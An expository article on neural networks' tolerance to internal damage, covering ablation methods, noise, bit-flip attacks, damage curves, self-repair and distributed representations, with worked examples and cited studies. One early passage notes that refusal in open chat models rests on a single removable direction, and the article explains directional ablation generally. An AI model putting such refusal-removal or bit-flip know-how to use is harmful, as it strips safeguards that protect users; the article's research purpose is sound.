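# Training neural networks to tolerate ablation or corruption of internal representations

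## What it means for a network to tolerate internal damage

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Internal damage is any change to those intermediate numbers, or to the stored parameters that produce them, while the network runs. A network tolerates a given kind and amount of damage if its output stays good enough for the task. Ordinary training gives most networks some tolerance, and several methods increase it, including dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step.

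Unreliable hardware is the oldest reason for wanting such tolerance. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, pointed out that even if each of the K supercomputer's 705,024 cores lasted a million hours on average, one would fail about every hour and a half. Analog chips are a newer case. They save energy by storing a network's weights as physical quantities and multiplying inside the memory itself, but the stored values drift and every reading adds noise. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) reports that this noise also degrades language models when it affects the intermediate attention values that a model keeps in memory as it generates text.

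Networks sometimes lose parts because engineers remove them deliberately or because of how the network is deployed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cuts a language model down to the components that one task needs, so that it runs faster. Other engineers spread one network over several machines, so part of the network is lost when a machine drops out. Tolerance to damage also matters for safety. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has a copy of a model can alter its internals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one removable feature, which is why there is interest in safety behaviour that survives tampering.

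### A small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a hidden layer of three units, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)

h₃ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The output is y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃. For the input (1, 2), the three units output 1, 1.5 and 1, so y is 4. The three unit outputs are the layer's activations, written as the vector h = (1, 1.5, 1). Activations change with the input. Training adjusts the weights (0.5, 2, −1 and so on), which stay fixed afterwards.

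A transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains the same parts in a different arrangement. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each block of the transformer adds to it twice:

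x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The MLP has the same structure as the small network, but with thousands of hidden units and a whole vector as its output. The attention layer consists of several attention heads that work independently of one another. Each head takes a weighted mix of the vectors at the current and earlier tokens, transforms it, and adds the result to the current token's vector.

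This additive arrangement affects how damage spreads. Nothing reaches the output of the small network if its whole hidden layer is zeroed, whereas zeroing a whole attention layer in a transformer removes one term from a sum. The other terms stay in the stream unless a later layer deletes them. Every later layer now works from an altered sum, though, so the effect spreads beyond the damaged layer. In practice, transformers can tolerate some of this damage. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) cites early studies in which removing a significant fraction of the attention heads did not necessarily hurt performance.

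### Kinds of damage

Ablation removes a unit, a layer or a direction by replacing its activation with another value. The table shows each common form of damage applied to the small network at the input (1, 2). The mean is taken over the inputs (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 3), and the resampled value comes from (2, 3).

| Damage | Formula | State afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | h = (1, 1.5, 1) | 4 |
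| Zero ablation of unit 2 | h₂′ = 0 | h′ = (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Mean ablation of unit 2 | h₂′ = average of h₂ over many inputs | h′ = (1, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Resample ablation of unit 2 | h₂′ = h₂ computed on another input | h′ = (1, 2.5, 1) | 6 |
| Directional ablation, r = (0, 0.6, 0.8) | h′ = h − (h·r)r | h′ = (1, 0.48, −0.36) | 3.32 |
| Additive noise | h′ = h + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²) | h′ = (1.1, 1.3, 1.1) | 3.7 |
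| Weight errors, σ = 0.15 | w′ = w(1 + σz), with z drawn from N(0, 1) | output weights (2.3, 1.7, −1) | 3.85 |

The first three forms of damage remove the same unit but replace its output with different values. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to supply some value. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since a unit whose activation hovers around 50 is in a very unusual state at 0. Mean and resample ablation keep the activation in its ordinary range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that they delete only the information that varies between inputs. The details differ between studies. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, averages over 20,000 samples and takes a separate mean for each token position.

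Zero ablation is not consistently the harshest of the three, although researchers often treat it that way. Two of the works above kept only selected components of a model and replaced all the others. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits*, zero replacement was so disruptive that the reduced model needed more components to keep performing well. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero replacement was the mildest method: the original prediction survived in 33% of cases, compared with 5% under mean replacement and 3% under resampling. A survival figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what replaced the missing components.

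Networks often represent a feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in activation space, which is a fixed mixture of many units. Directional ablation removes that direction by subtracting the component of h along the unit vector r, as in the formula. In the table, both affected units keep non-zero activations, but the mixture 0.6h₂ + 0.8h₃ is now exactly zero. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ablated the direction that separates positive from negative sentiment, and their model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. (A model at 90% on a two-way task would fall to about 60%.) Removing the direction at commas alone accounted for nearly half of that loss, so the feature was concentrated in one direction and partly at a few positions in the text.

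Unlike ablation, noise changes every value slightly without deleting any. Noise on activations is usually drawn afresh at each step, but weight errors can persist. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) model a programmed analog chip by drawing one set of weight errors with the formula in the table and keeping it for every input and every step of generation. At σ = 0.15, a weight of 2 typically lands between 1.7 and 2.3. Ferrando and colleagues describe a different kind of noise intervention, which perturbs the input, runs the network on the perturbed input, and transplants the resulting activation.

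Tolerating damaged inputs is different from tolerating internal damage. Kulakov and colleagues call a system "robust" if it copes with errors in its inputs and "fault-tolerant" if it copes with broken connections, wrong weights or inaccurate neurons, and they describe confusing the two as a common misunderstanding. In the small network, zero ablation of the second unit gave the activations (1, 0, 1). An input that produced them would need x₁ = 1 to make h₁ equal 1, and then x₂ = 2 to make h₃ equal 1, but those values force h₂ to 1.5. No input can put the network in that state, so training on corrupted inputs would not prepare the output layer for it. Such training may still help against internal damage in larger networks, but this cannot be assumed.

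### Random, aimed and adversarial damage

Damage to the same number of parts can be harmless or make the network fail, depending on how those parts are chosen. Let A(S) be the network's performance with a set S of k parts removed.

- Random damage strikes without regard to function, and the natural measure is the average of A(S) over all possible sets.
- Aimed damage removes the k parts that rank highest on some measure of importance.
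- Adversarial damage is the result of a search for the set with the lowest A(S).

For changes of limited size, the continuous counterpart of adversarial damage is the worst-case perturbation. This is the δ, with length at most ε, that maximizes the network's error on h + δ. By definition, the true adversarial minimum is never above the other two values. But searches in practice are rarely exhaustive, so a network may be weaker than it appears from the best search.

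Random damage often has little effect. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights, and for many architectures even 100,000 flips did not consistently lower accuracy. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) flipped up to 64 random bits in six convolutional networks and left the median accuracy of five virtually unchanged. Part of the reason is that all six store more than 90% of their parameter bits in coarse 8-bit numbers, where a flip does little, and the rest in high-precision numbers, where a flip does far more. The sixth network had the largest share of high-precision bits, 9.7%, and random flips reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of runs. Tolerating random flips does not show that a network can withstand an attacker who knows where the sensitive bits are.

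*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random and targeted bit flips in ResNet-18, an image classifier. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A targeted search then found 13 bits, out of 93 million, that when flipped reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level expected from random guessing among a thousand classes. There are roughly 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, so random trials would practically never find such a set.

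Targeted damage lies in between, and it has to be compared with random damage of the same size, because removing any large part of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated the components a language model relied on for one task, then a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and counted only the difference as the effect of targeting. The difference was clear for most tasks. But when the components were whole heads and MLPs, ranked by one of their two methods, ablating a task's own components hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the components of other tasks. Ranking individual hidden units gave much more selective damage.

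### The damage curve

A single measurement of performance under damage doesn't show how performance changes as damage increases. The damage curve shows this by plotting performance against the amount removed or the strength of the noise. Graceful degradation is a property of the curve's shape. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines it as a gradual decrease in performance as failures accumulate, without abrupt collapse. This is a weaker requirement than fault tolerance, which Kulakov and colleagues define as continued proper operation. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) makes fault tolerance precise by requiring the damaged network's output to stay within a distance ε of the intact network's output. Zeroing the second unit of the small network moved its output from 4 to 1, so the network meets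 this requirement on that input only if ε is at least 3.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's performance collapsed as they removed units. They ranked the units by how strongly each reacted to noise in the input, then zeroed the top-ranked ones cumulatively and recorded perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text; lower is better, and 18 means roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. The first row below gives their measurements for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The second row is hypothetical and shows the values if the fourth removal had raised perplexity as much as the third.

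| Units zeroed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, measured | 17.9 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 24.9 | 1,585,571 |
| Perplexity, hypothetical gradual curve | 17.9 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 24.9 | 30.2 |

The two rows are identical until the last column. Someone who stopped testing at three units would have reported graceful degradation. Disabling any smaller subset of the four units left perplexity below 25, so the fourth unit was not special. Qin and colleagues suggest that the surviving units compensate until too few remain. The subset results fit this explanation but do not show the compensation directly. Across 21 models, the number of units needed to raise perplexity at least tenfold ranged from 3 to 45, so the extreme cases are not representative. When the same researchers zeroed units at random in three models of about 70 billion parameters, perplexity rose only gradually up to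 1,000 units. A network's tolerance to damage therefore depends on how the damaged units are chosen as well as on the network itself.

Networks also start from different clean scores, so Feng and colleagues measure degradation as D(σ) = A(0) − A(σ), the clean score minus the score at noise level σ. They compared Llama-3-8B, which writes one token after another, with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked text over many rounds and can leave uncertain words open. With the main matrix multiplications on analog chips at σ = 0.15, Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 0.236, from 0.748 to 0.512, and LLaDA's fell by 0.074, from 0.702 to 0.628. LLaDA therefore scored lower than Llama on clean hardware but higher on noisy hardware. Differences in the models' training and prompts confound this comparison, but the diffusion model also degraded less in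 a pair of much smaller models matched in scale and training. Its error rose by 0.19%, compared with 0.75% for its counterpart.

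## Measuring how much damage a network already survives

Anyone who claims that a training method made a network more tolerant of damage needs to know how much damage the network would have survived without that method. The answer depends partly on choices the tester makes before the test.

### The procedure

The baseline measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose the part to damage: a weight, a unit, an attention head, a layer or a direction.
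2. Choose the value that replaces its output, or the strength of the noise.
3. Choose a task and a score, and record the intact network's score on examples that played no role in choosing the part.
4. Damage random sets of parts of the same size and kind, several times over, and record the average score and its spread.
5. Repeat with larger sets or stronger noise, and plot the damage curve for the chosen parts beside the curve for the random ones.

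*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing those heads lowered the score by 40.6%. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%, with a standard deviation nearly as large as that drop, so a single random draw would have been a poor guide to the typical drop.

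Ablating random units sometimes causes most of the damage that ablating targeted units does. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), replacing the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical rule with their mean values lowered accuracy by 7.9% on average, while doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.8%.

Li and Subramani turn the comparison into a single number. If A is accuracy, then

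necessity = (A(random set removed) − A(chosen set removed)) / A(intact)

Suppose a model scores 0.80 intact, 0.70 with a random set of parts removed, and 0.30 with the chosen set removed. The necessity of the chosen set is then (0.70 − 0.30)/0.80, or 0.5. The random set contains only parts outside the chosen set.

A small drop in score is also weak evidence of tolerance if the intact model scores close to chance. Li and Subramani tested five models on true-or-false logic problems, where guessing gives about 50%, and the intact models scored between 57% and 88%. A model that starts at 57% can lose only about seven points before it reaches chance.

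A test that zeroes units needs more random sets of units than a test that adds noise. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damages models that handle both images and text, and compares their naming errors with those of people with aphasia. Its results varied by 5.3% of their average under noise and by 23.6% under zeroing, because the choice of units mattered much more under zeroing.

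Ablating a random set of equal size controls for how much is missing, but not for where the damage enters the network. Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a stricter control in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds the change Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. In a separate run, they add Δ with its entries shuffled instead. If Δ is (−3, 0, 1), for example, the shuffled version might be (0, 1, −3). Both changes have the same magnitude and enter at the same place, but the shuffled one is unrelated to what the block computed. Any extra damage from the real ablation must therefore come from the block's content.

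MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with layers that process image patches in sequence. In the smallest version, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 points. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from disturbing the stream at that position, not from removing the block's content. Content mattered more in DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, where the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one.

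Kousar and Zia also show that the result depends on the score. In MambaVision, the real and shuffled ablations did nearly equal damage when measured by accuracy or by the rank of the correct class. The probability of the correct class, a finer score, differed slightly between them for particular blocks. Kousar and Zia interpret these differences as changes in the network's confidence, since the ranking of the classes hardly changed.

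### What to put in place of the missing part

Replacing a component's output can lower performance in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value, either because later layers respond as if the input were different or because the value is inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations and produces a state that never occurred in training. Two replacement values can delete the same information but differ greatly in how much spoofing they cause.

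Optimal ablation reduces spoofing as far as a fixed replacement can. It sets the component to the constant a* that does the least harm on average:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, M(x; a) is its output with the component held at a, and L measures the difference between them. A constant contains no information about the input, so holding the component at a removes all the information it carried about x. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less harm than the best constant. Resampling, for instance, draws a constant at random each time, and the average harm over many constants cannot be lower than the harm of the best one.

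The small network from the previous section shows how the methods differ. Its second unit outputs 1.5, 2 and 2.5 on the three inputs used there, and the output layer doubles that value. The table gives the average squared change in the network's output when each method replaces the unit's output.

| Replacement for unit 2 | Average squared change in output |
|---|---|
| Zero | 16.67 |
| Value resampled from the three inputs | 1.33 |
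| Mean | 0.67 |
| Optimal constant | 0.67 |

All four methods delete the same information, yet replacing the unit with zero appears 25 times as harmful as replacing it with its mean. The mean is also the optimal constant here, because the output depends linearly on the unit. Later layers of a transformer respond nonlinearly, so the mean and the optimal constant differ. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* compares the methods in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zeroing. Spoofing therefore accounted for about two thirds of the damage measured with mean ablation, and a larger share of the damage measured with zeroing.

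This method takes a lot of computation because no formula gives a* for a deep network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate model components, starts each constant at the mean, improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, and repeats this for every component.

Counterfactual ablation differs from all of these because the replacement depends on the current input. It replaces a unit's activation with the one from a nearly identical input that has a different right answer, such as 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15. Han, Andreas and colleagues compared it with mean and zero ablation in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), using the same units of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. They selected the 0.1% of MLP units that mattered most for one task, replaced their activations, and measured the loss of accuracy on other tasks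 of the same type.

| Type of task | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

On formal reasoning, the same units appear four or five times as important when their values are replaced with counterfactual ones as when they are replaced with the mean or zero. Han and colleagues explain that a counterfactual value pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas the mean and zero only remove information. Their selection of units probably widened the gap, because they chose the units where they estimated that a counterfactual swap would change the answer most.

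All three methods still supported that study's main conclusion, that ablating the units for one type of task hurts that type more than the others. Other comparisons show similar agreement about which parts matter. Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy losses from zero ablation and mean ablation of heads and MLPs. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked the parts of GPT-2 small by their role in recalling facts, and the first layer's MLP ranked first under zeroing, mean replacement and swapping.

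How closely zero and mean ablation agree depends largely on how far units' average activations are from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compared the two methods across seven language models. In five of them, the average activations were tiny and the correlation between the methods was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where many averages differ clearly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Checking the average activations first takes little work and shows whether the choice between the two methods matters for that model.

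The same reasoning applies to damaged weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced damaged weights with the average of the whole matrix. That average is very small compared with a typical weight, and the results were similar to those of zeroing. Using row or column averages instead made the generated text more variable.

Replacement methods agree less reliably when a test keeps a few parts of a network and replaces everything else, as in the survival figures from *Through the Looking Glass* given earlier. Replacing most of a network increases the effect of the replacement value. When the same paper removed the selected parts and kept the rest, the three replacement methods agreed to within seven points.

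When researchers measure tolerance, the type of fault often determines which value should replace a component's output. Zero ablation suits a broken circuit that outputs zero, even if zero is an unusual value for the network, because any way that value misleads later layers is part of the real damage. The optimal constant is better for measuring how much the network depends on the information in a component, and the mean is a substitute that takes less compute.

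### Image networks

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much damage an image classifier can survive after ordinary training. They mainly tested AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer consists of filters, each of which detects one small pattern anywhere in the image. They damaged one layer at a time and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five predictions.

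| Layer with half its connections removed | Share of images correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0.791 |
| First convolutional layer | 0.269 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.607 |
| Third, fourth or fifth | 0.708 or more |

Removing half of the connections to a late convolutional layer reduced the network's performance by about a tenth, while removing half of those to the first layer reduced it by two thirds. The later layers also tolerated noise. Changing every weight in one of them by a random amount, typically as large as the normal spread of weights in that layer, reduced performance by less than 6%. VGG-16, a deeper classifier, showed a broadly similar pattern under noise, though its second layer was surprisingly resistant.

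Removing whole filters hurt performance more than removing the same number of connections scattered across the layer. Cheney and colleagues suggest that a filter with some connections missing can still produce a rough version of its output, while removing the whole filter loses its pattern entirely. In the second to fifth convolutional layers, performance fell almost in a straight line as filters were removed. With scattered connections, it stayed high for longer and then fell faster. Both count as graceful degradation, but a test at 30% damage would make the network look much more tolerant of losing scattered connections than of losing filters.

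The first two fully connected layers were the most resilient. Removing 80% of the connections to either one lowered performance by less than 5%. Cheney and colleagues find this unsurprising because AlexNet's designers trained these layers with dropout. The result is at best suggestive evidence that dropout made them resilient, because fully connected layers also do a different job from convolutional ones. Separating the two explanations would require a second AlexNet trained without dropout.

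How much damage a network survives also depends on the difficulty of its task. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to tell apart either two handwritten digits that look very different or 7 and 9. They repeated the training from 100 random starting points, and the networks reached high accuracy on both pairs. As the researchers removed the smallest weights or added noise, the networks trained on 7 and 9 lost accuracy much sooner. When the team replaced every weight with its sign (+1 or −1), accuracy fell to chance on the hard pair but survived on the easy one. A tolerance figure from an easy benchmark is therefore likely to be too optimistic for a harder one, even if the undamaged network scores well on both.

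Newer image networks also tolerate the loss of a whole block, which is a larger part than Cheney and colleagues removed from most layers. Kousar and Zia found that removing one block from MambaVision lowered its accuracy by an average of 0.11 to 0.34 points, depending on which of the three sizes they tested, from a starting accuracy of 82% to 84%. In their two attention-only classifiers, the average losses were 1.7 and 2.1 points. Like transformers, these networks have a residual stream, which helps explain the small losses.

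### Language models

Language models broadly tolerate damage but are extremely fragile at a few points. According to studies cited by Kousar and Zia, the tolerance for missing heads described earlier extends to whole layers, and the random heads in Llama-3.1-8B fit that pattern. Even targeted damage can cause a smooth decline in performance, as it did when Han and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with increasingly large sets of units.

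| Share of top-ranked units replaced | Loss on the same type of task | Loss on other types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The last row involves tens of thousands of units, yet the model kept much of its ability on other tasks. The ratio between the two columns falls from 13 to less than 3 because larger sets include more units that many tasks share.

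Qin and colleagues, whose one-billion-parameter model in the previous section collapsed when a fourth unit was zeroed, found the same weakness in much larger models. Zeroing three of 1.1 billion units made a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model collapse. Llama-3.3-70B took seven, which raised its perplexity from 5.4 to 3.9 million. Size alone gave no protection, since Gemma-7B also needed only three, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23 and collapsed less severely.

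They illustrate the suddenness with a question about the capital of France, put to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. With one critical unit zeroed, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74. With two zeroed, the probability was 0.46, and "Paris" was still the top answer. With three zeroed, it fell to 0.000005, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher. An accuracy score on this question would have shown no damage until the third unit was zeroed.

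These units sit mainly in the outer layers, at the point where an MLP writes its result back to the residual stream. Qin and colleagues found the same units with every search text longer than ten tokens. Their search does not try every combination, so smaller fatal sets may exist. They also cite earlier work by Yu and colleagues (2025), which found that losing a single parameter in the same output matrices, called a "super weight", can do catastrophic damage.

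The smooth curve for Qwen2.5-32B is compatible with the collapse of its 72-billion-parameter relative because the two experiments were designed to find different things. Han and colleagues chose units that respond differently to two versions of a problem, and replaced each activation with its value on the other version. This swap has no effect on a unit that behaves the same way on both versions, even if that unit is necessary for processing every sentence. Zeroing the unit does reveal its importance. A baseline for a language model should therefore include zeroing the most sensitive units, as well as random damage and task-specific ablation.

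### Self-repair

Some of the tolerance in these results comes from later parts of the network, whose output changes when an earlier part is missing. This is self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) named the "Hydra effect" in a paper of that title. It happens within a single run and involves no retraining. Researchers detect it as follows:

1. Run the intact model and calculate how much each component's output directly raises or lowers the score of the right answer.
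2. Ablate one component, let all later components recompute their outputs, and record the new score.
3. Compare the fall in the score with the ablated component's direct contribution. If the fall is smaller, later components have made up the difference.
4. Look for the components whose own contributions changed.

A small example shows how this can hide an important part. Suppose three heads determine a model's margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. The model answers correctly when the margin is positive. Head A contributes 4 and head C always contributes 1. Head B comes after head A and partly opposes it, contributing 1 − 0.75A, where A is head A's contribution.

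| Condition | A | B | C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| A ablated, B recomputed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A ablated, B held at its old value | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| B ablated | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| A and B both ablated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating A lowers the margin by only 1, and the answer stays correct. A would therefore look unimportant in a test that counts correct answers, although it makes the largest contribution in the model. Ablating A while holding B at its old value lowers the margin by the full 4 and makes the answer wrong. Adding the effects of separate ablations is also misleading. Removing A lowers the margin by 1 and removing B raises it by 2, which suggests a margin of 4 with both removed, but the actual margin is 1.

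The loss of 1 is still a correct measure of tolerance, because the network does survive without A. But it doesn't show that A is spare and can be removed along with other parts.

Head B could be a backup that becomes active only when head A is missing, or it could oppose A all the time, so that the opposition disappears when A is removed. Partial ablation can distinguish these two cases, unlike full ablation. If A's contribution falls from 4 to 2, the output of a head that always opposes A shrinks in proportion, from −2 to −1, while the output of a backup with a threshold doesn't change until A's signal falls below that threshold.

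Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this kind of test on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP units carried about half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved those units by degrees from their value on a true statement towards their value on a matching false one, and measured how much each later component contributed at every step. Within the normal range of activations the relation was close to a straight line:

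E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the later component's contribution to the verdict, and λ is the strength of the signal from the central units. λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is fully reversed. Each component's slope γ is fixed, and a negative slope means the component opposes the signal, as head B does. Of the 81 later components that the central units could influence, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at strengths not used in the fit, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. One component in Gemma-2-9B opposed the verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and supported it by 3.9 once the signal was reversed strongly enough.

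These results favour constant opposition over emergency backups, and they help explain why the replacement value matters so much. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zero and the mean each correspond to a different signal strength on every prompt, so two ablations of the same unit can release different amounts of opposition. They also describe an earlier finding by McDougall and colleagues that fits this explanation. One head in GPT-2 small suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. Ablating an earlier component that promotes that token also removes what triggers the suppression, so part of the lost score returns.

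Normalisation is another possible source of self-repair. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before computing the output. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its second entry becomes 0.8 after division. If an ablation removes the 3, the length falls to 4 and the second entry becomes 1. The remaining signal grows without any later component compensating for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of self-repair to this rescaling, and concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

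The two conclusions do not directly contradict each other, because the newer figure comes from one true-or-false task and from components selected for output that favours or suppresses words for truth and falsehood. Ahmad and colleagues found the same straight-line pattern in GPT-2 small on a different task, but only in seven of the ten heads their method could reach. Constant opposition therefore looks like a common mechanism, but the evidence does not yet show it is the only one.

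Self-repair also needs enough layers after the damage. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers in models that make predictions from tabular data, then compared the prediction right after the damage with the final one. In several cases a large initial loss had almost disappeared by the last layer. One of the models, TabPFN 2.5, typically did not recover from damage to its early layers, even though this left the most layers for recovery. Early damage was also the most harmful in AlexNet, so the number of remaining layers cannot be the whole explanation.

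A tester has to remove parts together to find out whether they compensate for one another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the importance of every other attention head before and after ablating one head. A head that seemed useless in the intact model may prove essential once another is missing. When the replacement values are random, the method uses the same values in both measurements, so that any change in a head's importance comes from the missing head. Its ranking of heads in GPT-2 small stayed stable under four replacement methods.

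Kousar and Zia show that removing blocks one at a time can understate how much a network depends on them. Removing all the blocks of one type from MambaVision caused a loss 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Shuffled changes of the same size, applied to the same blocks together, compounded much less. The difference means that when a single block was removed, the remaining blocks had been making up for its missing content, so the small loss from removing one block was a poor guide to the loss from removing several.

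## How spreading information over many units protects it, and when it does not

A network can also survive damage without self-repair if no single unit holds much of the information. Connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks in the 1980s, expected any network that spreads its information widely to tolerate damage in this way. They were thinking of the brain, where losing nerve cells usually weakens an ability gradually and no single cell seems essential.

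### The claim and its first tests

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local and distributed ways of storing items. A local representation gives each item its own unit. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each item, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items.

They tested the second way on a small network that linked 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings. Thirty input units coded the letters, 30 output units coded features of meaning, and each of the 20 units in between helped represent many words. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests. Removing a unit typically made several words slightly less reliable, but the network lost no word entirely.

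In a network with one middle unit per word, removing a unit would lose a whole word and cause errors in 5% of the tests. The distributed network made errors in only 1.4%, because an incomplete signal was usually enough to produce the right meaning. Connections among the output units pulled a partial pattern towards the nearest learned meaning. Sometimes that was the wrong one, and in 83 of the 140 errors the network produced the exact meaning of a different word.

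Adding noise to all the middle units' connections at once did much more harm, lowering accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining quickly restored accuracy, and even words left out of the retraining improved. Hinton and colleagues saw this recovery as characteristic of distributed storage, since every connection had helped to store every word.

Hinton and Shallice applied the idea to a reading disorder in 1991. Patients with deep dyslexia may read RIVER as "ocean", and most of them also confuse words that look alike. Plaut and Shallice (1993) reported in *Deep Dyslexia* that lesions to a network that mapped spelling to meaning reproduced both kinds of error. They attributed this only partly to the network's distributed codes. Other properties also contributed, including its attractors, which are stable patterns that the network settles into from nearby ones. They also warned that predictions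 about damaged networks are suspect until someone simulates the damage.

Small (1991), in *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, objected that the "lesions" in such studies were inadequate for explaining neurobiology. This objection concerns the comparison with patients and does not affect the finding that the networks lose accuracy gradually. But engineers found that not every network degrades gradually. In the studies that Kulakov and colleagues review, Tai reported that a Hopfield network, an early model of memory, could tolerate losses of up to 40%, whereas Carter found that networks do not always tolerate the loss of units. Nijhuis and colleagues concluded that tolerance has to come from a suitable training scheme.

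### One unit or a hundred

Suppose a layer passes on a signal of size 1. In the local version, one unit holds the whole signal. In the distributed version, 100 units hold 0.1 each, and the next layer multiplies each value by 0.1 and adds the results, so each unit contributes 0.01 to a total of 1. In both versions, each unit fails independently with probability 0.1, and a failed unit outputs zero.

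| | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surviving signal | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 100 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Standard deviation | √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 | 0.01 × √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.03 |

Spreading the signal over many units doesn't change how much of it is lost on average, but it replaces a 10% chance of losing all of it with a near certainty of losing about a tenth. Whether this helps depends on how much of the signal the task needs.

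| Signal the task needs | Local version works | Distributed version works |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 90% | practically always |
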